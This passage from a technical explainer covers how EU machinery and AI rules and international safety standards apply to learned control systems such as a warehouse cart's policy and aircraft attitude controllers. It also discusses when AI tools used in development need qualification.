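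The classification can also be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues' table of aviation research marks attitude control as highly critical but rates it as a system that only supports a person's decisions. An attitude controller normally moves the control surfaces itself, too many times a second for a pilot to approve each command. An applicant who copied that rating might prepare too little evidence, although the rule about doubtful cases should prevent this.

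### Rules for machines on the ground

The warehouse cart comes under different laws. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a category for safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body has to assess these components. A similar category covers machines with such systems built in.

It is unclear whether a frozen policy belongs in this category, because it evolved during training but no longer changes by the time the customer receives it. A cautious manufacturer would assume that it does until an assessor agrees otherwise. The category also applies only if the learned part performs a safety function. An agent that has to stop the cart for people performs one, but an agent that only drives the cart while a conventional emergency brake prevents collisions does not. The choice between these designs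 can therefore change who has to approve the cart.

The Regulation requires that a self-evolving control system not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a limit on the ODD and the action set defined earlier. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the behaviour is meant to evolve after the sale. This assessment takes little extra work for a frozen policy, but would take much more if updates were planned.

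The EU's AI Act adds obligations for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that already need an independent assessment. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for such products, and a revision the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves it to 2 August 2028. Developers of aircraft systems will mostly meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules, because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law. This is why the aims of EASA's rulemaking refer to the Act.

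International standards are also changing. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, and ISO 22440, a draft on functional safety and AI systems. The draft matters for machinery because IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, was written for conventional electronics and software. Until ISO 22440 is finished, a manufacturer can apply IEC 61508 to the cart's emergency brake much more easily than to its policy network.

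According to ELISA, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This could affect developers even if no AI runs on their machine, since they may use a language model to draft temporal-logic formulas or a learned simulator to produce test results. For aviation, EASA suggests that such a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. A person can check a drafted formula against the written requirement, but nobody can check 6,000 simulated approaches one by one against a real floor, so a learned simulator that supplies them would have to be qualified.
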